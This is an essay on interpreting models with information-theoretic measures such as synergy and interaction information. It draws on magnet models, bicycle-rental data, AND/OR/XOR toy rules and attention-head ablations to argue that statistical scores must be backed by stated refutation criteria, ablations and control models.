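*Disentangling high-order mechanisms and high-order behaviours in complex systems* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes mechanisms, the rules that generate a system's states, from behaviours, the statistical patterns in those states. Either is "high-order" if it involves three or more variables at once. The paper warns against inferring a high-order mechanism from a high-order behaviour, because rules that link only pairs of variables can produce high-order behaviour.

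Their example has three magnets that can each point up or down, and each pair tends to point in opposite directions. With only two directions, at least one pair has to point the same way. Suppose the tendency is so strong that all three never point the same way, and the six remaining arrangements are equally likely. One magnet then gives 0.082 bits of information about another, while two together give 0.333 bits about the third. The interaction information is therefore +0.170, which indicates synergy even though no rule involves all three magnets.

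Pérez-Reche notes that the most random distribution matching every pair of magnets reproduces the behaviour of all three exactly, so connected information, the measure that distinguished the triadic system from the dyadic one, is zero here. Connected information comes closer than interaction information to testing whether a three-way term is necessary, but it still describes only a distribution. Pérez-Reche also points out that an unrecorded shared influence can make variables dependent even when they have no direct link. Two attention heads could be related in this way if both respond to the same punctuation mark. Ruling this out requires observing the shared influence or intervening to break it.

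The statistical description is still useful. Rosas and colleagues argue that a complete account needs both kinds of description, because a significant pattern can be present in the joint distribution and absent from every pair of variables. An analyst can also use the statistical description to choose where to intervene. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. That is far too many to ablate each one carefully, but an analyst can calculate scores for many groups from one set of recorded activity.

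Robiglio, Neri and colleagues (2024), in *Synergistic signatures of group mechanisms in higher-order systems*, tested whether such scores identify the right groups. They simulated magnets and social contagion in networks of 200 elements, where some groups of three had a three-way rule and others had only links between pairs. When the three-way rule was strong enough, groups that had it showed clearly more synergy over time, while a measure that added up the dependence between pairs hardly distinguished the two kinds of group.

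This is good support for using synergy to choose what to test, but synergy alone does not prove that a group has a three-way rule, because groups without one also showed some. The evidence came from comparing the two kinds of group. A low score does not rule out a three-way rule either, because the difference between the groups appeared only for some strengths of the rules. In the magnet model, it disappeared once the links between pairs were strong enough to align the whole system.

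In *Where is the information in data?*, Murphy and Bassett (2024) defend a similar use for single inputs. Their method passes each input through a channel with limited capacity and finds which differences between its values are most worth keeping. Applied to hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., it found that the most useful single bit roughly divides the day into night, commuting hours and everything else. With 7 bits in total, it predicted better than models that add up separate effects of the inputs. Murphy and Bassett leave the prediction rule as a black box and claim only to show where the relevant information is. That narrower claim is easier to support, and it suggests specific tests, such as changing a case's time from night to rush hour.

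### Judging a reported result

Suppose a report finds an interaction of +0.189 bits between income and credit record, and concludes that a bank's model approves a loan only if both are satisfactory. A reader can test this conclusion by writing down what would refute it, changing the input frequencies, ablating the inputs separately and together, and running the same analysis on models with known rules.

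Unless researchers state what result would refute an explanation before they test it, they can make almost any result fit. If the explanation here is right, removing either condition will turn every approval into a refusal. It is wrong if some approved applicants remain approved without a steady income, as would happen under an OR rule, which also has an interaction of +0.189. Riedl and Rosas set such conditions for their own conjectures. For example, they predict that a reasoning model has less synergy in each pass through the network than a standard model, and they count equal or higher synergy as a refutation.

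*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends testing an explanation against explicit alternatives. Pérez-Reche's criteria for replacing a complex model with a simpler one help define those alternatives by specifying which simpler models to allow, what they must reproduce, and how closely. Whether a simpler model is good enough can depend on which ones are allowed. With fair inputs, a model that adds an effect of income to an effect of the record explains only two thirds of the variance in AND decisions. If the simpler model may also apply a threshold, it can give each condition one point and approve anyone with two, which reproduces AND perfectly. The claim that "the model needs an interaction" is therefore too vague to test unless it specifies which simpler models are allowed.

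The next step is to recompute the scores under other input frequencies and correlations. The scores will usually change, but this undermines the explanation only if the explanation depends on their values. In the skewed exclusive-or example, exchanging the frequencies of X1 and X2 exchanges their scores, so a claim that the model relies more on X1 would fail, but a claim that either input can reverse the output would still hold.

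The analyst then tests how the inputs combine by ablating them separately and together. The table shows how often the output changes when the analyst replaces the ablated inputs with independent fair bits.

| Model and case | X1 ablated | X2 ablated | Both ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR, both inputs 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| AND, both inputs 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| AND, both inputs 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Exclusive-or, any case | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
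| Output copies X1, any case | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

When either input is enough to keep the output the same, ablating both does more damage than the separate ablations combined. When the output needs both, ablating one already does much of the damage, so the joint effect is smaller than the sum. *C04 — Partial Information Decomposition*, a guide to analysing groups of attention heads, rightly says that synergy does not establish causal necessity and recommends follow-up ablations. But it predicts that ablating pairs with high synergy will do more damage than the sum, which is the pattern expected when one head can substitute for the other. The two AND rows show that the same rule can produce either pattern, so the analyst should keep the results for individual cases.

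Finally, the analyst should run the whole procedure on models with planted rules. The planted data described in the section on estimation test whether the scores are calculated correctly, but not whether the analyst draws the right conclusions about a model from them. The planted models should include cases that could lead to the mistakes a reader is worried about: an input that is correlated with the output but unused, a rare value that overrides everything else, and a pair of rules, such as AND and OR, that have the same scores. If the claim is about internal steps, the analyst has to set the weights by hand, because networks trained on exclusive-or can compute it in different ways.

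An untrained network is also a useful control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that many methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Its title refers to a study in which standard analyses of a dead salmon's brain scan appeared to find responses to human emotions. An untrained network still computes some function, so its scores need not be zero. But if the analysis produces an equally convincing explanation for it, the explanation of the trained model is not evidence of anything the trained model learned.
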